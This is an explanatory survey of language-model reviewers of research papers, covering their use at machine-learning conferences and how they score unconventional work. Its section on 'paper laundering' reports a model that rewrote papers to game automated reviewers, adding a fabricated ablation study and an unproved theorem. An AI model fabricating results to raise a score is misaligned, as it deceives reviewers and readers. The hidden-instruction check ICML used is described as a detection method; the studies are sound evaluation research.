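# Automated reviewers of research papers and ideas, and how they treat unconventional work

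## What is an automated reviewer, and where is one already used?

An automated reviewer is a large language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text), together with its instructions and any added tools, that takes a research paper or idea and returns a written review, a score or both. Conference organisers, individual reviewers and builders of automated research systems now use them. In some places the model only comments alongside human reviewers, and in others its score determines whether a human expert looks at the paper at all. A central open question is how these systems treat work that is sound but unusual. Human reviewers can also mistake unfamiliar work for flawed work, but there are many of them and their judgements differ, whereas a single model may judge every paper a conference receives.

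### Peer review, and why one conference supplies most of the data

Most research goes through peer review before a journal or conference publishes it. The authors submit a manuscript, and the organisers send it to several researchers who know the field. Each writes a review listing strengths and weaknesses, and at machine-learning conferences usually also gives numerical scores. The authors can often reply. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Organisers can also reject a submission on their own authority, called a "desk rejection", usually because someone broke a rule.

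In computer science, the leading conferences have the prestige that journals have in other fields, and their growth has strained the supply of reviewers. AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 the year before. It needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the size of the previous one, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026).

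Most of the evidence on automated reviewers comes from another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which posts submissions, reviews and scores on the public site OpenReview. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that no other major machine-learning conference releases all of its decisions, including rejections. Researchers can therefore give a model an old ICLR submission and compare the model's verdict with the human one. But ICLR papers are about machine learning, and most report experiments run on a computer, so these results may be a poor guide to how the same model would handle a field study in ecology or an argument in history.

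### One automated reviewer, step by step

The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, uses existing language models to propose an idea, write and run the code, and draft a paper. Its builders wrote an Automated Reviewer to judge those papers in bulk.

A software library extracts the raw text from the PDF, leaving out the images. (The team tried adding a model that can process figures and saw no consistent gain.) OpenAI's o4-mini then reviews the text. Its prompt tells it that it is an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue, and includes the guidelines that NeurIPS, another leading conference, gives its human reviewers. The model fills in a form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and ethical concerns, followed by scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence level and a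 preliminary accept or reject.

The program repeats this five times with the same model and the same prompt. The five reviews differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, so they are more like one reviewer reviewing the paper five times than five different reviewers. The model then receives all five reviews, with instructions to act as an area chair, be critical and cautious, and find the consensus. It produces one combined review with a decision.

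Yamada and colleagues report that these decisions match ICLR's about as well as one human committee matches another. For unusual work, two design details matter more than this agreement. The reviewer looks nothing up, so it judges a paper's claims against what its model learned in training. The prompt also largely sets the bar for acceptance, so a low score can come from the prompt's wording as much as from the paper. In one trial, the reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected 15% of those that ICLR had accepted. When told to lean towards rejection if uncertain, it accepted only 18% of ICLR's rejected papers but rejected 41% of the accepted ones. With the opposite instruction, it accepted 88% of the rejected papers. The samples were small, with margins of error of about ten percentage points, but these swings are much larger than that.

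### Where scores act inside a research system

The Automated Reviewer evaluates only finished papers, but other models inside The AI Scientist make similar choices much earlier. In the version that starts from human-supplied code, the model that proposes an idea also rates it from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It gave one idea for improving a type of image-generating model scores of 9, 8 and 8. The system then searches the scientific literature and removes ideas that are too similar to published work.

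In the more open-ended version, the system runs experiments as a branching tree. GPT-4o picks which working branches to extend, based on performance, how training progressed and the quality of the plots. At the end of each stage, a model chooses the most promising experiment as the starting point for the next, and the system drops the others. The system can therefore drop a line of work that starts out messy, or that shows no improvement on the usual measures, without anyone writing a review of it.

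Yamada and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer's own scores to compare versions of the system, and concluded that newer underlying models and more computing time both yield better papers. Both conclusions depend on the reviewer's standards. If it tends to score a certain kind of paper higher, then the measured improvement includes a shift towards that kind of paper.

### The workshop test

The team also submitted three generated papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the agreement of ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to the conference, with a lower standard for acceptance. This one, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited reports of ideas that had failed to work. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which. One generated paper, which reported a negative result, received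 scores of 6, 7 and 6, putting it above the average threshold for acceptance and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the first, but the team withdrew it because it had decided in advance to withdraw any generated paper.

This was the first time a paper written entirely by an AI system had passed such a review, though the standard was modest. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team judged none of its three papers good enough for the main conference. People chose two of the ideas from a pool of 25 and one from a pool of 136, then selected among 30 attempts at experiments and 37 write-ups, checking for fit with the workshop's topic, working code and correct formatting. Yamada and colleagues reply that the same three papers would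 have existed without this filtering, only at greater cost and among many others. That is true, but the success rate of one in three applies to papers that people selected, not to the system's ordinary output.

Outsiders were lukewarm. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider said that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into a venue with that acceptance rate. Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, said a paper costs around $140 and takes up to 15 hours to produce. At that price, the number of papers needing review could rise very quickly.

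### Three forms of automated reviewer

The AI Scientist's reviewer is a general-purpose model with a prompt. Most reviewers in use take this form, although the rest of the system varies a lot. They are the easiest kind to build and change, because making a new reviewer only requires writing a new prompt.

Developers can also train a model further on past papers paired with their human reviews and scores. This changes the model itself and pulls its judgements towards those of the people who wrote the reviews, including any habits they had. The organisers of Agents4Science, a 2025 conference described below, used past reviews without retraining their models. They rewrote the prompt repeatedly until the scores tracked those that human reviewers had given to a sample of ICLR papers.

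Other automated reviewers judge ideas before the research is done. Some score each idea, as The AI Scientist does with its own proposals. Others only pick the better of two ideas, which produces a ranking but no passing score. These reviewers have no results to inspect, so they cannot check whether the conclusions follow from the work. They have to rely on how plausible and interesting an idea seems and how closely it resembles earlier research, and an unusual idea risks being judged poorly on all three.

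### Where models already review papers

Much of the use is unofficial. After ICLR 2026 made its reviews public, Bradley Emi of Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran the software on them. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the software classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. ICLR let reviewers use a model for spelling and grammar, but having one write the whole review could breach its code of ethics.

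Emi has a commercial interest in the result, so the error rate matters. As a control, he ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it labelled none of the human-written ones as fully generated. This is good evidence against false alarms on purely human text, but weaker evidence about reviews that a person thought through and a model then heavily rewrote, since reviewers in 2022 had little means of producing them. The 21% therefore describes the wording of the reviews, and it is harder to know how many of those reviewers also let a model judge the paper. Emi thinks many did, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, but reviewers who rely on models may also be more generous to begin with.

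The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set two policies for reviewers' use of language models in 2026. Policy A banned it. Policy B was meant to allow help but not judgement. Reviewers could ask a model to explain the paper, find related work or polish the finished review, but not to give strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write a draft. Authors said whether they required Policy A, and the organisers matched papers with reviewers accordingly.

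They then checked whether the Policy A reviewers had kept their word. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid an instruction in each submitted PDF where a human reader would not see it. The instruction told any language model to include two phrases in its review, which the organisers had drawn at random for that paper from a list of 170,000. When both phrases turned up, a person inspected the review. The check caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having a submission considered, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. They also concede that the method is easy to evade and mostly catches people who paste the PDF into a language model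 and copy out the answer. The 1% is therefore a lower bound, and it isn't comparable with ICLR's 21%, which measures something different.

AAAI, by contrast, supplied the model itself. For its 2026 conference, Biswas and colleagues gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Their system is far more elaborate than The AI Scientist's reviewer. It assesses a paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related literature, and it criticises and revises its own draft before a final quality check. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. The reviews gave no score or recommendation, though the senior committee members who decided which papers went forward could read them. More than half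 of survey respondents found the reviews useful. The system was instructed to cite only work published at relevant venues in its literature search, which guards against unreliable references but may disadvantage unconventional papers whose sources lie in another field.

Agents4Science gave models the most power of any of these venues. Its organisers wanted to see how AI systems perform as authors and reviewers, and they required every paper to have an AI system as its lead author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) each scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6, using the same prompt and the NeurIPS guidelines. The 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went to a human expert, who did not see the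 models' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48 after weighing the human and model reviews. The other 174 papers, more than two thirds of the complete submissions, never reached a human expert, so no expert could correct the scores if the models undervalued a good but unconventional paper.

Conferences have since moved towards supervised use. AAAI is keeping the arrangement for 2027, with two reviews in the first phase plus one from a model, which it calls "non-decisional". ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, which covers its next conference, permits limited help, but reviewers who use a model to write or edit any part of a review must disclose it and attach their original assessment in their own words. Similarly, the *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, lets a model assist but requires reviewers to read and judge the paper themselves.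 ICML also planned to let authors have an advanced model review their drafts before the 2026 deadline.

The published rules do not cover every use of models. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, note that ICLR 2026 used models to screen papers before review, and that conferences rarely disclose such automation. Some funders have also begun to run grant proposals through models.

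### What "unconventional" can mean

A paper can be unconventional in several ways, and a reviewer that tolerates one may still penalize another. Its question may be new, such as how a model's mistakes change its users' habits, in a field that competes on benchmark scores. It may combine ideas that rarely appear together, for instance by using the mathematics of epidemics to explain how errors spread through a computer system. It may contradict the consensus, for example by reporting that a widely trusted technique does nothing. Or it may take an unusual form, such as a close study of one case, an argument without experiments, or a report of a series of failures.

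None of this makes a paper unsound. A paper is sound if its conclusions follow from the work it reports, whether or not anyone finds that work important or familiar. The study of users' habits is unsound if the author questioned twelve friends and generalised to everybody. The epidemic model fails if errors do not spread by contact as it assumes, and the attack on the trusted technique fails if the author tested a badly configured copy. A close study of one case is unsound if it presents its findings as true of all cases. In each example a reviewer can identify the particular step that is at fault, which a reviewer who objects only that "nobody does it this way" has not done.

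Conventional papers can also be unsound. When Yamada and colleagues had The AI Scientist work on predicting text, a common failure was code that leaked the upcoming text to the model being tested. The resulting scores were impressive but didn't measure how well the model could predict text, and a paper based on them would still have had all the expected sections, tables and graphs.

The NeurIPS form separates soundness from contribution and presentation, so in principle a reviewer could mark a paper as strange and correct, but the overall score combines them again. A paper on a new question is likely to lose points for contribution, and a paper written in an unusual form is likely to lose them for presentation. Contradicting the consensus is probably the riskiest of these departures, because a surprising result is some evidence of a mistake, and a reviewer who cannot find the mistake may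 mark down soundness anyway. What counts as unusual also depends on the venue. For example, the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop specifically asked for negative results.

A paper is *out of distribution* for a reviewer if it is unlike the examples on which developers trained or tuned that reviewer, so that the accuracy they measured may no longer hold. The three AI Scientist papers at that workshop are an example. The team had checked the AI Scientist's reviewer against full ICLR papers and the standards of a top conference, but the workshop papers were four pages long and were about things that go wrong. With its usual prompt, the reviewer rated all three below the bar for acceptance. After the team recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, the reviewer rated one above the bar, the same one that the human reviewers favoured. Three papers are too few to show that this correction works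 in general. The team could make the correction only because it knew in advance how these papers differed from the usual ones, and there is no such warning for an unorthodox paper in an ordinary pile of submissions.

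## How closely do automated reviewers agree with human reviewers?

Most tests of an automated reviewer compare its verdict with the one that human reviewers gave the same paper. But human reviewers often disagree with each other, so even an excellent reviewer would match them only part of the time. A fair test compares how closely the model agrees with human reviewers to how closely those reviewers agree with each other.

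### How often human reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice measured how consistently human reviewers judge the same papers. In 2014, its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with more papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The 2021 chairs picked a tenth of all submissions at random, gave each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split them into two committees. Neither committee knew that the other existed.

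The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Because most submissions are rejected, even two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would disagree on only 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees agreed more on weak papers. Of the papers that one rejected, the other accepted only 14.9%. Some disagreements were over borderline papers, and the rate falls to 16.0% if near misses count as agreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

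The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. Most accepted papers get a poster at the conference, and a few get a "spotlight" or a talk, called an "oral". One committee picked 29 papers for spotlights or orals and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Scores show the same pattern. Researchers usually compare them with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586 by the end of the process. Individual reviewers agree much less. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found a correlation of 0.264 between people reviewing the same paper, using 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main language technology conferences. It also quotes a correlation of 0.180 for reviewers at ICLR.

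Averages agree better because the quirks of individual reviewers partly cancel out. Huang and Zhou (2026) measured this effect for ICLR 2025 in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. About a third of the variation in a single reviewer's scores (0.327) came from differences between papers. For the average of about four reviewers, the share was 0.663. Because that average is still noisy, even a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation of only about 0.815 with it. A single human reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.445 with the average of the others. So a model with a correlation of 0.45 does about as well as one more human reviewer, at least at ICLR.

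### Matching the decision

Yamada and colleagues described The AI Scientist's reviewer as comparable to humans, using the 2021 NeurIPS experiment as the human benchmark. They tested the reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions its underlying model might have seen in training, and on papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so a reviewer cannot score well by rejecting everything. The reviewer scored 0.69 on the older papers and 0.66 on the newer ones. One NeurIPS committee's decisions, treated as predictions of the other's, also scored 0.66. The drop on newer papers is within the margin of error, so memorised decisions probably explain little of the result.

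However, the two scores of 0.66 reflect opposite errors. The NeurIPS committee was strict, rejecting 52% of the papers that the other committee accepted and accepting 17% of those that the other committee rejected. The model was lenient on the 2025 papers, rejecting only 17% of the papers that ICLR accepted and accepting 52% of those that ICLR rejected. Leniency helps good papers of every kind, including unconventional ones, but the trials with different instructions showed that this system's leniency depends heavily on the prompt.

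Whether the model or the human committee scores higher also depends on the measure. The committee had the higher plain accuracy, at 0.73 to the model's 0.63. The model had the higher F1, at 0.67 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of good papers a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct, and it tends to be higher when a sample contains more accepted papers. A reviewer that accepted everything would score about 0.61 on the 2025 ICLR papers and about 0.42 on the NeurIPS ones, so much of the model's lead probably comes from the larger share of accepted papers in its sample. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, but it cannot correct for the humans and the model having judged different papers at different conferences.

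Baumann and colleagues tested how well human and AI review scores predicted acceptance at ICLR 2026. They used the 8,015 papers that had at least one review classified as fully AI-generated and at least one other review, and averaged the scores from each kind separately. Human scores predicted the decisions better, with an AUC of 0.822 compared with 0.710 for AI scores. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, and guessing would give 0.5.

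The gap of 0.11 is large, but it probably overstates how much better a human reviewer is than a model, because the test favours the humans. The human scores fed into the same decisions they were used to predict. The AI-written reviews appear to have been submitted by actual reviewers, so they had some influence too, but they were only about a fifth of all reviews. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so the human average usually combined more reviews and contained less noise. The people who submitted the AI-written reviews may also have chosen some of the scores themselves.

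In a separate test, Baumann and colleagues ran AI reviewers on 60 papers. The correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.15, while the models agreed with each other much more. Hatzel and colleagues point out that human reviewers also agreed poorly with each other, with a correlation of 0.137 in a subsample of the same research.

Newer models can separate accepted from rejected papers when they review from scratch. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 300 ICLR 2026 papers, of which 100 had been accepted as orals, 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected. They matched the three groups by topic so that a model could not succeed just by favouring a fashionable subject. GPT-5.4 and Claude each gave accepted papers a median score of 6 and rejected papers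 a median of 4, while Gemini's medians were 8 and 6.

None of the three models could tell orals from posters, whereas the human reviewers' scores differed, with medians of 6.5 for orals and 5.33 for posters. However, the human scores again helped to determine which papers became orals. A second group of humans might also have failed this test, since the NeurIPS committees agreed on almost none of their top choices. The more worrying result is that GPT-5.4 and Claude scored the orals lower than the human reviewers did, while roughly matching them on posters and rejected papers. If a model pulls the best papers' scores towards the middle, an unusual paper loses its main advantage, which is the high scores it would have received from the few people who loved it.

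The most favourable result comes from the maker of AIPR, a commercial-style reviewing platform. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested AIPR on 300 ICLR 2026 papers and found an AUC of 0.82 with the small model GPT-5.4-mini. The full GPT-5.4 reached 0.87 on 100 of those papers. The small model's scores correlated at 0.52 with the average human rating, slightly above the 0.445 that Huang and Zhou found for one human reviewer at ICLR 2025. Georgantas has an interest in the outcome, but published the hypotheses and the standard for success before comparing any score with a decision, which makes it hard to select flattering results afterwards.

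A one-paragraph prompt asking GPT-5.4 for a score from 0 to 100 reached 0.80 on the same 100 papers as AIPR, which uses thousands of words of instructions and searches the literature. The difference between the two results was too small to rule out chance. Most of the ability to predict decisions seems to come from the model, and the rest of AIPR mainly makes the score more consistent between runs.

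Georgantas proposes using the score only to flag weak papers for a second look. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers that GPT-5.4-mini scored in the lowest fifth, compared with half of the whole sample. But the 59 papers in that fifth included two orals. That is a good error rate for flagging papers, though it would be much worse for discarding them, especially if the mistakes tended to fall on the same kind of work.

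### Matching the score

Models can also be compared with people on the scores they give, and in one study a model seems to match human reviewers' scores more closely than another human does. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had several models review 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, drawn evenly from 21 research areas. For each paper, they set aside one human reviewer's score and averaged the rest. They then measured how far that score and each model's score were from the average, and converted the distance into an "alignment" score, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, compared with 0.835 for the human reviewers, 0.811 for GPT-5.5 and 0.791 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

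An automated reviewer can beat humans on this measure by avoiding extreme scores, without any insight into the paper. Suppose four people give a paper 3, 5, 6 and 8. Their scores are on average 2 points away from the mean of the other three. A program that gave every paper a 5 without reading it would be on average only 0.67 points away from those same means.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did more than this, because its scores also separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.71, which is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues converted its scores into probabilities of acceptance, the average squared error was 0.215, compared with 0.250 for giving every paper the same probability. A model can therefore be closer to the average human score than a typical human is and still be only modestly good at predicting which papers were accepted.

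Hatzel and colleagues compared models with a constant guess on the 1-to-5 scale of ACL Rolling Review. A guess of 2.5 for every paper was off by 0.68 points on average, and the best combination of model and prompt they tried was off by 0.65. They also report correlations of up to 0.385 between models and humans, higher than the human figure of 0.264. But for each paper they used the human reviewer whose score was closest to the model's, which makes agreement look stronger than it is.

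Mediocre papers lose little when a model gives them a middling score, but unconventional papers may be more likely to divide their reviewers. If one reviewer gives a paper an 8 and another gives it a 3, the area chair has a reason to read it closely. A model that gives the same paper a 5 will score well on agreement with human reviewers, but it will hide the disagreement that would have prompted the area chair to take a second look.

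### Useful criticism

Authors also want reviews to tell them what is wrong with their paper, and the evidence for automated reviewers is stronger for this feedback than for scores and decisions.

The best study is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026). It covers 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) reviewed the manuscripts that the journals' human reviewers had originally seen. The team split every review into individual criticisms, and 45 scientists with expertise in the relevant subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 of them. They judged whether each criticism was correct and, if it was, whether it mattered and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

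On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The other two models did not differ significantly from the top human reviewers. The comparison is demanding because it uses the best of up to three experts for each paper. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the top human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the problems the models raised did not appear in any human review.

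Some of this advantage comes from the study's design. The models could give no more than five criticisms per review and had to support them with quotations. They averaged 4.2 criticisms, while the human reviewers, who had no such instructions, averaged 8.8. The human reviews therefore probably contained more minor remarks and less quoted evidence. A reviewer who lists only the main problems will score better on a measure that averages over criticisms. Even so, the models often found real problems in specialised papers.

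Automated reviewers' mistakes are more relevant to unconventional work than their average performance. Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share. Three accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long documents, and treating minor issues as serious. Poor knowledge of methods could especially harm a paper that borrows a method from another field, because the reviewer may mistake an accepted practice for an error. The study cannot show how often this would lead to a wrongful rejection, because journals had published all 82 papers and the experts rated criticisms rather than verdicts.

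Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members about the AAAI-26 pilot of AI reviews and received 5,834 voluntary responses. Respondents rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three criteria, respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors and give unhelpful suggestions.

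These ratings measure what people thought of the reviews, and the mix of people rating human reviews differed from the mix rating AI reviews. Authors supplied about two thirds of the responses about human reviews but under a third of those about AI reviews. Authors may well be harsher towards a human reviewer who has just recommended rejecting their paper, whereas AAAI's AI reviews made no recommendation. The preference for AI reviews was also stronger among authors than among committee members.

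Among the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the review had changed their view of the paper.

A reviewer who is good at finding faults may still be bad at judging whether they matter. Every paper has faults, so an accurate list of them doesn't settle whether to accept it. For an unconventional paper, the decision often depends on whether a new question or method is valuable enough to justify accepting an imperfect first attempt. Neither study tested how well automated reviewers judge this.

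### Why studies reach opposite conclusions

Even with the same measure and the same conference, results vary widely.

| Study | ICLR papers | Reviewer | AUC for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues | 2025 | The AI Scientist's reviewer | 0.65 |
| Baumann and colleagues | 8,015 from 2026 | AI-written reviews, averaged | 0.710 |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | 504 from 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 |
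| Georgantas | 100 from 2026 | GPT-5.4, one-paragraph prompt | 0.80 |
| Georgantas | 300 from 2026 | AIPR with GPT-5.4-mini | 0.82 |
| Georgantas | 100 from 2026 | AIPR with GPT-5.4 | 0.87 |

Better models may explain part of the range, but the choice of papers also matters. In Georgantas's sample of 300, a third of the accepted papers were orals, compared with about 4% at ICLR 2026 as a whole. Orals should be easier to tell from rejected papers than borderline posters are, so a sample with many orals makes an automated reviewer look better than it would in ordinary use.

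Huang and Zhou showed with a single model that measured agreement with human reviewers can depend heavily on which papers are scored. They asked GPT-4o-mini to score ICLR 2025 papers after reading only the title and abstract. On 232 papers chosen to cover the whole range of human scores, its correlation with those scores was 0.422. On all 11,513 scored submissions, most of which were close to the borderline, the correlation was only 0.204. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so these results are weak evidence about the best current reviewers.

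Huang and Zhou's results also show that a reviewer can put papers in a sensible order and still make useless decisions. GPT-4o-mini gave 97% of the 232 papers a score between 6 and 8. With a passing score of 6, it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that humans had scored below 6. When Huang and Zhou moved the passing score so that the model rejected the same share of papers as the humans did, its decisions improved, but on the full set they were still only a little better than chance. This reviewer will therefore look much better in a study that reports the correlation than in one that reports decisions at the original passing score.

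Models also differ widely in how high they score papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Llama-3.3-70B gave scores 1.50 to 2.43 points above the human average, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 was about half a point below it on ICLR papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that average scores for the same 504 papers ranged from 3.55 with GPT-5.5 to 8.02 with Qwen3 VL. A conference that switched models without changing its passing score could go from rejecting most papers to accepting nearly all of them.

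Some models barely distinguish between papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large on papers that humans had clearly rejected, clearly accepted or found borderline. The average human scores for these groups ranged from 3.4 to 6.8, but both models, working from the text alone, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Their averages for the clearly accepted papers were within half a point of the human average, so a test using only those papers could wrongly suggest that the models were excellent reviewers.

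A finer scale can reveal differences that a coarse one hides. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had GPT-5.4 rate papers on ICLR's own scale, and the median score was 6 for both posters and orals. AIPR scores papers out of 100, and in Georgantas's larger sample it placed 56% of the 50 orals in its top band, compared with about 41% of the 100 posters. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that models may partly distinguish better accepted papers from weaker ones even when their rounded scores are identical. More than half of all papers still scored between 64 and 71.

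Agreement also depends on the prompt. Hatzel and colleagues tried five, ranging from a bare request for a review to detailed guidelines with instructions to act as a senior expert. GPT-5.4's correlation with human scores averaged 0.246 across the prompts but reached 0.381 with the best one. A team that reports only its best prompt will get a higher figure than a conference that has to choose its prompt in advance.

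Contamination can distort results in two ways. A model may have seen a paper's decision during training, which would inflate its measured accuracy. Yamada and colleagues found little sign of this, and the studies of ICLR 2026 chose models whose training data ended before the decisions came out. The human scores can also be contaminated, because an average of ICLR 2026's official scores can include scores from the AI-generated reviews that Emi detected. A model may have suggested some of those scores. Unless researchers remove those reviews, some of the agreement they measure between models and humans could be agreement between models.

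### How a good average can hide a failure on rare papers

Most of these figures are averages over ordinary submissions, and readers can learn very little about a small group of papers from an average. Suppose a conference receives 950 ordinary papers and 50 unconventional ones. If an automated reviewer makes the same decision as the human committee on 75% of the ordinary papers (about 712) but only 40% of the unconventional ones (20), it agrees on about 732 of the 1,000 papers, or 73%.

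These invented numbers show how little a serious failure would change overall agreement. The reviewer does worse than a coin toss on the unconventional papers, yet its overall agreement drops by less than two percentage points. In a test of 300 papers, a common size in this research, the margin of error is about five points either way. Only 15 of those papers would be unconventional, so the failure would add about five disagreements. Noticing them would require sorting the papers by how unusual they are, but these studies sort by decision, score or research area, which are poor substitutes.

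Sorting them would still not show whether the model or the human reviewers were right. If human reviewers undervalue unconventional work, a model could reach 75% agreement on those 50 papers by making the same mistakes, and a fairer model would appear less accurate. Measuring unfairness to unusual papers therefore requires evidence of their quality other than the original reviewers' scores.

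## Can a generated or rewritten paper earn a better score than its content deserves?

Researchers can test an automated reviewer without knowing how good any paper is. They change a paper in ways that should not affect its scientific merit, have the same model review both versions, and compare the scores. Three teams that did this in 2026 all found that wording alone can change the score, but they disagree about how much and why.

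### The laundering experiment

Baumann and colleagues use the term *paper laundering* for having a language model rewrite a paper, without adding scientific content, so that an automated reviewer scores it higher. They had an automated reviewer assess 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. A second model then read each paper and its review and rewrote the text to earn a higher score. It ran no new experiments, and nobody checked the rewrite before it went back to the reviewer. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

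The team tried four versions of the rewriting instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5), making 24 combinations. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the 10-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Some papers lost points, but more papers gained than lost with every reviewer.

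A gain of 0.45 from laundering is modest for any one paper. On the scale the reviewers used, 4 is just below the bar for acceptance and 6 is just above it, so the gain covers less than a quarter of that distance. It is also about the size of the random variation between reviews. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the same papers ten times each, the scores for a given paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5. But unlike random variation, which helps some authors and hurts others, laundering pushes scores up for anyone willing to pay 25 cents. At a conference where thousands of papers are close to the threshold, that could change many decisions.

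Baumann and colleagues then looked at what the rewriting had changed. On average, the model added 52 hedging words per paper, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. It also added 34 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. The team read five of the papers that had gained at least one point. Most of the edits were stylistic, such as a more confident abstract or a longer list of contributions, but some additions looked like science. The model gave one paper an ablation study, a test of how much each part or setting of a method matters, with accuracy figures for experiments that nobody had run. It gave another a theorem without a proof. Because the team chose these five from the papers with large gains, we can't infer from them how common such inventions were among all 60.

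### Does clearer writing deserve a higher score?

The higher scores may have been deserved, because presentation is part of what a reviewer judges and a rewrite that untangles a confusing explanation improves the paper. Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewriting aimed at the reviewer's preferences rather than at substance, and that authors are responsible for everything in their papers, including whatever a model invents. Their reply is convincing for the fake ablation study, but it doesn't show that the other gains were undeserved. The rewriting model was instructed to clarify explanations and supply missing material as well as to raise the score, and Hatzel and colleagues criticise the experiment because nothing restricted the model to cosmetic edits. The 0.45-point gain is therefore an unknown mix of real clarification, style and fabrication.

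Macharla Vasu and colleagues separated style from content more carefully. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of the 504 ICLR 2026 papers in their sample four times: with confident wording, with cautious wording, with the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native English writers, and with those typical of non-native writers. The instructions required it to keep the evidence and the scope of every claim the same, and to use correct academic English in every version. Six models then reviewed each version without seeing the others.

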